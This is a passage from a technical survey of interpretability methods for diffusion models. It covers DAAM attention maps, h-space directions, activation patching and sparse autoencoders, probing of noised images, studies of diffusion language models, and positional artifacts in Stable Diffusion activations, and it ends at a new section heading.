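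GANs are much easier to probe in one respect, because the later layers compute the image from a given layer's activation alone, so that activation determines the whole image. Bau and colleagues could therefore assume that a layer contained information about trees and ask only how the layer encoded it. An activation in a diffusion model determines much less of the image, because skip connections bypass it, later denoising steps follow it, and a stochastic sampler adds fresh noise afterward.

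### Which obstacles were real

For each image, a GAN has one activation per layer, while a diffusion model has one per layer at every step. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes this as a separate latent space at each timestep and tests whether any one layer determines the image. The experiment generates two images in parallel and copies one layer's activations from the first into the second at every timestep, which is activation patching over a whole generation. In most of the models, some layers carried over the layout, others the content, and others the colours and surface detail. No single layer carried over everything, whereas a GAN's latent vector would. The layers that mattered most were late in the first half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, around the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the second half in Kandinsky.

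A diffusion model has no single place where it keeps its representation of an image, so finding one is impossible in principle. Researchers can still probe a chosen layer at a chosen timestep, as Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg did in 2023.

The lack of a class score looked more serious at the time. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of an image each word of the prompt influences. They rejected gradient methods as intractable because these would need a backward pass for every pixel through all the timesteps. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so 30 steps would require about 7.9 million backward passes through the denoiser. That many are needed only to make a separate map for each pixel. A researcher who sums up the image in one number, such as an outside classifier's score for "dog", needs 30. Such a number can therefore replace the missing class score,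 although the explanation will depend on the number chosen. Tang and colleagues also reported that small perturbations led to very different images. Using fewer backward passes doesn't help with that, since a gradient is a poor guide to a model whose output changes abruptly.

Drift is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues point out that token activations have very different distributions at low and high noise, so a probe or an SAE fitted at one timestep may fail at another. A researcher can fit a separate one for each timestep, or supply the timestep as an input, as *TIDE* does. Supplying the timestep may help only slightly. In the better of two training setups, an ordinary SAE's reconstructions of held-out activations had a cosine similarity of 0.962 with the originals, compared with 0.964 for one that received the timestep. Drift is therefore an engineering problem for reading activations,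 but whether a feature at one timestep is the same feature at another is a question of principle that can't be settled by good reconstruction scores.

A text-to-image system combines a text encoder, a denoiser that runs many times, a decoder and a guidance rule, and a researcher can intervene in any of them at any step. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why methods for diffusion models are "fragmented and architecture-specific". Language models, by contrast, have mature software such as TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers the same access to activations in many different models. The many parts make diffusion models harder to study, but a software library can remove most of that difficulty. According to Prakash and colleagues, NNsight, a general library for recording and editing activations, already covers diffusion models to some extent.

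Compute is an obstacle mainly for the most ambitious methods. Huang and colleagues report training their SAEs for 40 hours on eight A100 GPUs. A linear probe on one layer at one timestep needs a tiny fraction of that compute. Compute requirements therefore explain why hardly anyone has studied every layer at every timestep, but not why so few people had probed even a single layer by 2022.

Access to model weights probably explains more of the delay. Tang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google withheld the weights of their leading text-to-image models, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, so outside researchers couldn't examine the activations. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights in 2022, and Tang and colleagues published their analysis the same year. Smaller models that don't take text prompts had been open to inspection for longer, so the best remaining explanation for the delay in studying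 them is that few researchers looked. One of the first groups to look found structure in frozen models without having to train them.

### Attention maps and bottleneck directions

That group was Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, who worked with generators of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. They studied the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, which they named h-space, and looked for directions that change one attribute of the image, such as a smile. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out the procedure. It begins by running DDIM backwards on a real image to find a matching seed. During part of the new generation, it then adds a shift d to the bottleneck activation h_t. The denoiser runs once with the shift and once without, and the DDIM step combines the results:

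x_u = a_u c′_t + s_u n_t

Here c′_t is the clean estimate from the shifted run, and n_t is the predicted noise from the ordinary run. Combining them in the DDIM step prevents a change in the noise term from cancelling much of the shift's effect. Suppose the shift changes the predicted noise by 1 at some pixel. At t = 500 the clean estimate then changes by −s_t / a_t. After scaling for t = 400, this contributes −0.442 × 0.960 / 0.280, or about −1.52. If the noise term changed as well, it would add back 0.90, leaving −0.62. With smaller steps the two contributions cancel almost completely.

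The mixture helps but is not essential. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports successful edits without it, and omitting it saves one of the two runs at each step. Even without the mixture, small changes can add up over a whole generation.

Kwon and colleagues list four useful properties of h-space. The same direction has the same effect on different images (homogeneity). Doubling a direction doubles its effect, and adding directions adds their effects (linearity). Disturbing the activation doesn't ruin the image (robustness), and a direction has much the same effect at different timesteps (consistency). *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* tested homogeneity and consistency again, using a single direction for all timesteps. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that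 bottleneck activations from different artists' styles stayed in separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined.

This was evidence from the start that the model uses the activation, because changing it changed the image. It doesn't show that the model normally controls smiles at the bottleneck, since other layers may do so too. Schaerf's experiments suggest that the bottleneck matters much more in some models than in others, and diffusion transformers have no bottleneck.

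Tang and colleagues took a different route, also in October 2022. In a cross-attention layer, each image position spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the prompt. The layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. Their method, DAAM, enlarges all these maps to the size of the image and adds them up:

D_k(x, y) = sum of the weights on word k at position (x, y), over all heads, layers and timesteps

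To turn the map for "monkey" into an outline, DAAM keeps the positions where D_k is at least a fraction τ of its maximum. With τ = 0.4 and a maximum of 50, for example, it keeps positions that score 20 or more.

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and outlined the objects by hand. For 80 common kinds of object, DAAM's outlines had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 64.8%. Marking the whole image scored 20.4%. STEGO, a segmentation method trained without labelled outlines, scored 35.8%, but it was at a considerable disadvantage because it wasn't given the prompt. CLIPSeg, which was given the words and had been trained on labelled outlines, scored 78.6%. DAAM's score was only slightly lower, at 60.8%, on images generated from captions with randomly swapped nouns.

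The maps also helped diagnose failures. Stable Diffusion tended to draw "a giraffe and a zebra" as one animal or the other, and the maps for such similar nouns overlapped more when the image was wrong. The maps for adjectives spread far beyond the objects they described. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed.

DAAM handles the lack of a single activation by adding all the attention maps together, which discards their order in time. A word that matters only in the first five steps can have the same map as one that matters only in the last five. A map that closely matches an object's outline also does not prove that the attention weights produced the object. Later methods recover some of the lost detail. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores each head by its relevance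 to a visual concept and combines the maps selectively. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate so that users can compare how the maps of different words develop.

Research on the internals of diffusion models lagged behind GAN research in depth rather than in time. GANs appeared in 2014, and Bau and colleagues published *GAN Dissection*, which they believed to be the first systematic analysis of GANs' internals, in 2018. DAAM and h-space came about two years after the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, but neither study produced an inventory of what individual units do, backed by ablations, as *GAN Dissection* had done.

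### Where the tools stood in 2026

Feature visualization took the longest to arrive. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 as latent visualization by optimization (LVO). Visualizing a feature at every timestep would give 1,000 pictures, so they count how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each timestep and keep up to three peaks. At each peak, LVO repeatedly adjusts a clean latent z to increase the feature's activation. The denoiser takes a noisy input, so LVO adds fresh noise to z before each denoiser run, in the amount that suits the timestep. Penalties keep the values of z within the range that the decoder can handle. The search starts from an image generated with the same feature boosted. Without that starting point, every trial ended in high-frequency noise.

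Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared single channels with SAE features from the same layer. One channel produced a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. One SAE feature produced a recognizable human figure at two of its three peaks, and another produced strokes from top left to bottom right. The real images that most activated this second feature had only a diagonal composition in common, which would have been hard to spot from the images alone.

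The results are promising but limited to one layer of one fine-tuned model, and the researchers judged them by eye. Adding the right amount of noise, the step with the clearest theoretical justification, made no consistent difference. The visualizations also pushed the diagonal feature to an activation of 10.6, when its maximum in normal use is 3 to 4. The network may therefore process such images differently from ordinary ones, a doubt that Geirhos and colleagues also raised about classifiers. Compute was not the barrier, since each visualization took about a minute on one GPU and the whole study about 96 GPU-hours, although it reused an SAE that another group had trained.

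DreamReader addresses the software problem with an open-source toolkit that lets researchers record, patch, ablate and steer activations in the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder, at any timestep. It also brings over methods from language models, such as using the gradient of a probe to push activations toward a concept. In one demonstration, Prakash and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train a small intervention that adds spectacles to a picture. For the cartoon lion Simba, it worked in the first half of the U-Net, but for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the second half, and some other prompts remained difficult. A common interface makes such differences easier to find but doesn't remove them. The toolkit also doesn't yet support newer Flux-type models.

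For images, whether the tools are "rarely applied" now depends on the tool:

| Tool | Still rare? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | No | Probes for depth and other properties since 2023 |
| Concept directions | No | Kwon and colleagues and many successors |
| Activation patching | No | Schaerf; built into DreamReader |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Huang and colleagues and the earlier studies they cite |
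| Dissection of single units | Partly | Some work traces concepts to units, but on a smaller scale than for GANs |
| Feature visualization | Yes | Szokalski and Modrzejewski, one layer |
| Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM | Yes | Attention maps largely took their place |
| TCAV's significance test | Yes | Researchers use concept directions to edit images, seldom to test sensitivity |

The last two conclusions are the least certain, because it is hard to prove that something is rare. They are consistent with Prakash and colleagues' comparison of DreamReader with eight other code repositories, which covers attention maps, patching, concept directions and SAEs but has no category for gradient saliency or TCAV's test.

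### Diffusion language models as a test

Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. Diffusion language models instead revise a whole passage over many steps. They are a useful test because they generate output through repeated, partly random steps, as image diffusion models do, but keep the architecture that most interpretability software was written for. If the classifier tools fail because of repeated denoising, they should also fail on diffusion language models.

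Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma by adapting its autoregressive model Gemma 4. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calls it "for the most part, a standard transformer". The model starts with 256 random tokens and predicts the token at every position at once. After each step, the sampler keeps the tokens with the most certain predictions and replaces the others with random ones. Sampling can take 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16. For every position, each step also passes on an average of the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities.

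In follow-up experiments, linear probes for 56 concepts, trained on Gemma 4, kept most of their accuracy on DiffusionGemma without retraining. Directions found in Gemma 4 for concepts such as happiness also steered DiffusionGemma's writing in most cases. These results show that the new training left many representations in place. However, the probes were tested on ordinary texts rather than half-finished ones, so a single probe might not work at every denoising step.

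The logit lens, which multiplies an internal activation by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes most likely, gave mixed results. Engels and colleagues used it on the vectors passed between steps and found that they could reduce each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3% without hurting the model's scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position. This worked partly because the vectors are averages of token embeddings to begin with. Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens to work well on the layers inside a step, and they don't know why.

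Their case studies show why a reading from one step can mislead. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text omits a digit that the calculation needed.

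Engels and colleagues leave several standard experiments for others. As far as they report, nobody had patched activations from one denoising step into another or traced the components responsible for behaviour specific to diffusion. They also suggest checking whether some components specialize in early or late steps. For the tools that researchers have tried, the test supports the view that unfamiliar architectures and missing software caused much of the delay. It is an easy test, because DiffusionGemma inherited its weights from Gemma 4 and its noise consists of wrong tokens rather than Gaussian values added to an image.

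Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, looked for changes that probes could miss. Masked diffusion models hide tokens behind a blank symbol instead of replacing them with random ones. Kong and colleagues compared two of these models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the autoregressive models from which other groups had made them, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 respectively. For each task, they used gradients to score every connection between a model's components and kept the top 1,000 as the model's circuit. They then measured each circuit's average layer and the overlap between the two circuits, calculated as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either.

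| Task (Qwen2.5 and Dream) | Denoising steps | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who received an object | 1 | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Give a later year than the one stated | 2 | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Fill a gap in a sentence | 3 | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 12 | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that the circuits share about 324 of their 1,000 connections, and 0.008 means about 16. In the first task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%.

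Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves the old circuits on tasks where the answer depends on earlier text, such as the first two, and reorganizes them on tasks where the answer depends on the whole passage. The change in depth supports this better than the overlap, since the gap-filling task has a higher overlap than the naming task. But the number of denoising steps rises with the change in depth, from 1 to 12. The same order appears in the LLaMA-2 pair, where the average layer moves up by 1.6 with one step and down by 5.6 with two, 9.2 with four and 11.8 with thirteen. The type of task and the number of steps could each explain the pattern, and running the same task with different numbers of steps would help to separate them.

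These findings are consistent with the success of the probes on DiffusionGemma, because a concept can remain readable in the same layer after training has moved the computation that uses it. But the best layer to probe or patch in an autoregressive parent may be the wrong place to start in the diffusion model. In the number task, Dream's circuit was on average almost 12 layers earlier than Qwen2.5's.

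## Probing images to which noise has been added

The simplest way to probe a diffusion model is to imitate its training. A researcher takes a real photograph, adds a known amount of noise and runs the denoiser once. The label the probe is trained to predict exists before the network runs, as it does when probing a classifier.

### The procedure

To test whether a model's activations reveal dog breeds, for example, the researcher would:

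1. Take a labelled photograph x_0, or its latent if the model is a latent diffusion model.
2. Choose a timestep t and draw Gaussian noise e.
3. Compute x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e.
4. Run the denoiser once on x_t and t, usually with an empty prompt, and save the activations of every layer of interest.
5. Repeat this for many photographs, train a separate probe for each layer and timestep, and score it on new photographs.

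One run of the denoiser gives the activations at every layer, but each timestep needs a separate run. With 10,000 photographs, ten timesteps and 12 layers, the researcher runs the denoiser 100,000 times and trains 120 probes. All the noisy copies of a photograph have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognizing individual photographs.

In this procedure, x_t always comes from a real image, whereas during generation it comes from the model's own earlier steps. A probe that works on noised real images may therefore do worse during generation.

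### Early results

*Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk et al., 2021) used these activations to predict what kind of object each pixel belongs to. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (Xiang et al., 2023) used them to classify whole images. DIFT (2023) finds corresponding points in two images without training a probe. Given the left ear of a cat in one photograph, it searches a second photograph for the position with the most similar activation.

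*Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three lines of work found the best performance at an intermediate noise level. Researchers have since tried to explain this peak, and have shown how much a score depends on how they handle the noise.

### One photograph, many activations

Unlike a classifier, a denoiser produces a distribution of activations for each photograph, because the activation at a given layer and timestep changes with each noise draw.

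Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how wide these distributions are. They ran 2,048 photographs through several models with 128 noise draws each, and computed two quantities:

W = average squared distance between an activation and the mean for its photograph

B = average squared distance between a photograph's mean and the overall mean

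W is the variation in the activations due to noise, and B is the variation due to the choice of photograph. In a transformer trained to predict clean images, the ratio B/W, averaged over the layers, was 17.7 when the input was 25% noise (0.75 times the image plus 0.25 times the noise). It fell to 4.4 at 50% noise and to 1.5 at 75% noise, where a new noise draw changes the activations almost as much as a new photograph does.

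The most direct of the three common ways to deal with this is to use one draw of noise at a time. Liang and colleagues drew fresh noise each time they used a photograph to train the probe, then tested the probe on three sets of draws and reported how much the score varied. This measures what a probe can extract from a single noisy image, which is all the denoiser receives in one run.

Another option is to average the activations over K draws, as DIFT does with eight, which reduces W to W/K. But the average can contain details that no single noisy image preserves. Eight independent noisy copies of a photograph hold as much information about it as one copy with √8 (about 2.8) times less noise. A probe on averaged activations may therefore overstate how much information about the image the denoiser's activations contain in any one run.

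The last option is to give the network a clean photograph with a nominal timestep. At t = 0 this works poorly, because there is no noise to remove. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) found that average activations in the middle of the network fell towards zero as the noise disappeared. A researcher could instead pair the clean photograph with a higher timestep, such as 261, but the network was not trained on such mismatched inputs.

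In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by training a copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net that receives clean photographs and no timestep, while the frozen original receives noisy versions of the same photographs. Small additional networks, which do receive the timestep, predict the original's activations from the copy's. Training makes the predicted and actual activations as similar as possible across all noise levels. It took 400 steps, or about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the additional networks can be discarded afterward.

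Stracke and colleagues tested the copy on about 12,000 pairs of images with marked corresponding points, counting a match as correct if its error was within 10% of the image size. CleanDIFT beat DIFT by 1.79 percentage points when DIFT averaged eight draws of noise, and by 2.81 when it used one. Averaging therefore improved DIFT's score by about one point, less than the gain from switching to the copy. However, the copy is a different network, and its input includes details that noise hides from the original. Its scores show what can be learned from the original's activations over many noise levels, but not what the original computes at any one level.

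Stracke and colleagues also estimated how much of the original network's activations is a response to the noise. They ran the network on the noise alone, scaled the activations by a single number, and checked how well they matched the activations for the noisy photograph. Even at t = 261, the setting used by DIFT, the scaled activations accounted for a substantial part of the variance. Activations for the clean photograph did not fully account for the remaining variance, and at medium noise levels a considerable part appeared only at those levels.

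### Layers, noise levels and labels

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, compared layers and noise levels in four models. They used an empty prompt and trained a small convolutional network, Diff-C, on the activations. For the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog, the test accuracies were:

| Model | Layer | t = 25 | t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
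| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 69.97% | 68.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second decoder block | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Bottleneck | 56.80% | 56.15% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Second decoder block | 84.74% | 81.77% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (works on pixels) | Bottleneck | 61.16% | 54.08% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (works on pixels) | Second decoder block | 84.08% | 76.09% |
| DiT (a transformer) | Block 10 | 87.49% | 80.89% |
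| DiT (a transformer) | Block 14 | 88.61% | 83.02% |

In the three U-Nets, the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice between these two noise levels. Accuracy was highest partway through the decoder, the U-Net's second half. It was about 19 to 28 points higher in the decoder's second block than in the bottleneck, the narrowest layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it then dropped sharply in the third block.

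Diff-C has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, so it can do some of the breed recognition itself. It also receives a finer grid from the decoder than from the bottleneck, which may account for part of the difference between the two. The table therefore shows how well a fairly strong probe can identify breeds from each layer, and a linear probe might rank the layers differently.

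The best noise level depended on the labels. Accuracy was highest at low noise for pet breeds and aircraft models, and at intermediate noise for Caltech-101, whose categories include elephants and sailing ships. This is plausibly because breeds differ in small details, which noise hides first, whereas an elephant's outline remains visible under much more noise.

*Revelio* also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and measured how mixed the classes were among the ten images that most activated each feature. For Caltech-101, the bottleneck's features were the purest, with a score of 9.35 against 21.33 for the second decoder block (lower is purer). Diff-C still did better on the decoder block, though by a smaller margin than for pets. The purity score is doubtful because it is the standard deviation of the class labels. If the classes are numbered from 1 to 101, five images from class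 1 and five from class 2 count as much purer than five from class 1 and five from class 101, although the two sets are equally mixed.

Prompts can distort such comparisons. When a CLIP model supplied a prompt based on each photograph, accuracy on pets rose from 88.69% to 90.97%, while accuracy on aircraft fell from 65.07% to 64.98%. *Revelio* acknowledges that the gain on pets may have come from information in the prompt.

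### Why accuracy often peaks at an intermediate noise level

Adding noise can only remove information about a photograph. An ideal classifier with unlimited computing power would therefore be most accurate on the clean image and become less accurate as noise is added. If a probe's accuracy rises instead, the denoiser must be making the class easier for the probe to read, by more than enough to offset the lost information.

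Li and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified model of images, in which each of K classes has its own small set of directions, at right angles to those of the other classes. An image of class k varies strongly along its own directions and weakly, by a factor δ, along the others. The strong variation represents what makes something a dog, and the weak variation represents incidental details such as the background. The noisy image is x_0 + σe, where σ is the noise level.

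When the class is known, the ideal denoiser shrinks the two kinds of variation by different amounts:

share of class signal kept = 1 / (1 + σ²)

share of incidental detail kept = δ² / (δ² + σ²)

Since δ is small, the second share falls much faster. With more noise, the denoiser therefore removes more of the incidental detail, which makes the class more prominent in what remains. But more noise also makes the class harder to identify. The denoiser weights each class by how well it fits the noisy image, and as σ grows these weights all approach 1/K, so the denoiser preserves the wrong classes' directions as well as the right one's.

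Li and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the activations. Apart from a factor that changes slowly, it is proportional to

[(1 + (σ²/δ²) h(w₊)) / (1 + (σ²/δ²) h(w₋))]², where h(w) = (1 − δ²)w + δ²

Here w₊ is the average weight on the correct class and w₋ is the average weight on each incorrect one. The following example uses three classes and δ = 0.2, with weights chosen for illustration:

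| σ | Class signal kept | Incidental detail kept | w₊ | w₋ | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.005 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14% | 0.87 | 0.065 | 15.6 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.225 | 4.2 |

At σ = 0.2 the denoiser identifies the class with near certainty but keeps half of the incidental detail. At σ = 1 it removes nearly all the detail but often gets the class wrong. The ratio of class information to incidental detail is highest between these two noise levels.

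The theory assumes that each class occupies its own flat subspace, which isn't true of real classes, and its network is a shallow one designed to suit such data. Li and colleagues therefore also tested trained U-Nets from models that Karras and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, linear probe accuracy rose and then fell as the noise level increased, and so did a version of the signal-to-noise ratio estimated from the activations. This supports the general account, though two curves with a single peak can resemble each other for other reasons.

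The theory also suggests why the peak for pet breeds in *Revelio* was so close to zero noise. In the theory, small variations are irrelevant to the class. If the label depends on fine detail, noise removes the detail needed to identify the class, and most of the benefit of adding it disappears.

The peak can also disappear when a model memorizes its training images. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on enough images produced new pictures, and their probe accuracy peaked at intermediate noise, while networks trained on few images memorized them, and their accuracy only fell as noise increased. In a single long training run on 4,096 images, the peak was present at first, then faded as the model's outputs increasingly copied training images. Li and colleagues propose the peak as a sign that a model generalizes, but their evidence comes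 from classification tasks and fairly small networks.

### The training target and the data space

A probe's score can depend more on what the denoiser was trained to output than on how much noise the image contains. A denoiser can be trained to predict the clean image, the noise or, as in many recent models, the velocity, which in the simplest version is the clean image minus the noise. Liang and colleagues found large differences between the activations of these three kinds of model, even though any one of the predictions, together with the noisy input, determines the other two.

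They trained 12-block transformers on ImageNet and fitted linear probes for its 1,000 classes. After block 11, with inputs of 50% noise, the probes reached these accuracies:

| Data | Network predicts | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Velocity | 4.56% |
| Pixels | Clean image | 27.54% |
| DINOv2 features | Velocity | 81.07% |
| DINOv2 features | Clean features | 80.09% |
| DINOv2 features | No denoiser, noisy input only | 80.49% |

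The gap between 4.56% and 81.07% is mostly due to the data. The diffusion model with the higher score adds noise to features from DINOv2 instead of to pixels. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without labels, and its features already separate objects well. A linear probe on the noisy features scored 80.49% before they entered the denoiser. Passing them through 11 blocks added only 0.6 points, so we can infer very little from the high score about what the denoiser learned.

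The 50% noise did little damage because the probe averages the features over 256 image positions. The noise at each position is independent, so averaging makes it 16 times smaller, while the class information is largely shared between positions and survives. The same kind of probe scored 79.37% on clean features, slightly less than on noisy ones.

The pixel models share the same data and differ only in their training target. Liang and colleagues trace the resulting difference to the residual stream, the running vector for each image patch to which every block of a transformer adds its output. A network that predicts velocity has to output the noise as well as the image, so its residual stream must carry the noise to the last layer, and every block has to work on noisy vectors. A network that predicts the clean image can discard the noise early.

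The size of the burden depends on the data. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, but clean patches are so regular that eight directions account for 90% of their variance. Velocity takes 668 directions to reach 90%, because it includes noise, which varies equally in all 768. When Liang and colleagues added new noise to the same photograph, activations near the end of the network that predicts velocity varied almost six times as much as those in the network that predicts the clean image.

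The velocity model's probe accuracy was at most 6.80% at any layer, compared with 35.05% for the model that predicts clean images. Changing the architecture raised it. Liang and colleagues widened the residual stream and assigned separate parts of it to small regions of each patch, which added little computation. Their model still predicted velocity, but its probe accuracy after block 11 was 27.81%. Three other designs, which carry the noisy pixels to the output by a separate route, also made classes much easier for a probe to decode.

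These experiments are good evidence that carrying the noise makes class information harder for a probe to read. But the plain velocity model also generated very poor images, with an FID of 139.83 against 10.19 for the model that predicted clean images (lower is better). Some of the gap in probe accuracy may reflect how badly the model learned in general. A velocity model that generates good images might score much higher than 4.56%.

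### Recovering the noise itself

If a network has to carry noise to its output, a probe should be able to find that noise inside the network. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, tested this in a pixel transformer trained to predict noise, using the noise they had added as the label for each probe.

The design sets an exact limit to compare the probe results with. The network first reduces the 768 values of each patch to 128, then expands them again. The expansion can't restore what the reduction removed, so at least 640 of the 768 independent noise components are lost. The best guess for a lost component is its average, zero. No probe can therefore explain more than 128/768, or one sixth, of the variance of the noise.

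Kang and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's embedding and on the output of each of its 12 blocks, at six noise levels. All 78 scores were below the limit of 0.1667. At 90% noise, the score was 0.1666 at the embedding and 0.1665 after the last block, so at every depth the probes recovered nearly all the noise that had passed the bottleneck. At 5% noise, the score after the last block was 0.083, because the image makes such faint noise harder to isolate.

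The lost noise also explains why the model failed. Computing the clean estimate multiplies errors in the predicted noise by s_t / a_t, which is 19 when the input is 95% noise. The squared error per pixel value must therefore be at least 19² × 5/6, or 300.83, and the measured error was 300.84. A network with the same bottleneck that predicted clean images had an error of only 0.11, because predicting clean images doesn't require the discarded noise.

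In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and tried networks of different widths. The probes now had to recover the whole noisy input from the last hidden layer, at 50% noise:

| Network width | Noisy input recovered | Error in clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 78.34% | 0.0196 |
| 896 | 93.60% | 0.0160 |
| 1,536 | 99.18% | 0.0152 |

Wider noise predictors kept more of the input and denoised better, but keeping more of the input may not be directly linked to better denoising, because wider networks also have more parameters. Networks that predicted clean images could denoise accurately even though the input was harder to recover from them. Removing noise therefore doesn't generally require a network to keep the noise readable, and some denoisers keep it readable because of what they have to output.

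This probably also applies to the noise that Stracke and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's activations. That noise makes it harder to classify photographs, but it is part of what the network has to predict.

### A sparse code without labels

The probes so far test for properties that a researcher chose in advance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues instead asked how a denoiser organizes images by itself. They trained a fairly small U-Net on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, without labels, prompts or a timestep input. For each photograph, they averaged each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block over all positions and many noise draws, which gave a list of 512 numbers.

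To measure how many channels are active, they used the participation ratio of the list a:

PR = (Σ |a_i|)² / (512 Σ a_i²)

If 128 of the 512 channels are equally active and the rest are zero, PR = 128² / (512 × 128) = 0.25. The measured values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, equivalent to about 100 to 150 equally active channels. Activity became less sparse through the first half of the network, then more sparse in the middle and second half. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take this as evidence that the first half extracts patterns and that the network starts removing noise in the middle block.

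One group of channels responded to most photographs, and the other responded to only a few, such as those with dog faces, a bird on a branch or a regular lattice. The lists were fairly stable across noise levels, except near zero noise. More noise mainly made the values larger without much changing their proportions.

To see what the list captures, Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new images while forcing each image's list to match a chosen photograph's. The new images had the photograph's overall layout and similar textures, but the details were in different places. A probe could not have shown this, because it tests only for the property in its labels. But the researchers judged similarity by eye, and the averaged list is not an activation from any single run.

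When they grouped photographs by their lists, the groups only partly matched ImageNet's classes. The algorithm grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and one group contained various round objects. Starting the algorithm from the centres of the labelled classes gave much the same result. *Revelio* found something similar in a different model, where many bottleneck features responded to animals in similar positions, and breed was much easier to read from the decoder. A probe for breed could therefore score poorly at the bottleneck even though that layer represents images in considerable detail.

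### Position signals and other artifacts

A good score can also be misleading. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, examined three versions of Stable Diffusion at t = 50, using 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes. They looked at the activation at each grid position and found three patterns in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had little to do with what the photograph showed there.

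First, a linear probe could predict a position's row and column from its activation alone, with over 90% accuracy in the lower blocks, which have the coarsest grids. Coarse grids make the task easier because they have fewer rows and columns, but the lower blocks still did better when Loos and Linhardt made the task equally coarse for the others. They didn't establish the cause. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point to one possible source in convolutional networks, where the zeros used to fill in beyond the image's edges give deeper layers information about location.

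Position information matters most for probes that label each part of an image. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a sky probe could score well by using position alone. One can control for this by shuffling the labels among photographs while keeping each label at its position, then retraining the probe. Any remaining accuracy above chance comes from position. Methods such as DIFT have a related problem, since two activations may be similar only because they come from the same part of the grid.

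Second, activations at the corners were unusually similar to one another, even between unrelated photographs. To rule out the content as the cause, Loos and Linhardt compared the same image regions under two conditions. They either cropped the photograph before running the network, so that the regions lay at the corners, or ran the network on the whole photograph and discarded the outer positions afterwards. In several layers, the similarity was higher when the regions had been at the corners. The results for the edges as a whole were inconclusive.

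Third, about a quarter of the photographs produced small patches, mostly 2 × 2 positions, with abnormally large activations. They occurred in the second decoder block, which gave the best breed accuracy in *Revelio*, and continued into the next. A patch stayed in the same place across layers but moved when the timestep changed. Loos and Linhardt suggest that the network may use these patches to store information about the whole image, as some vision transformers do, but they did not test this. If the network does this, a probe reading one of these positions could detect an object elsewhere in the photograph.

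## Probing images while they are being generated

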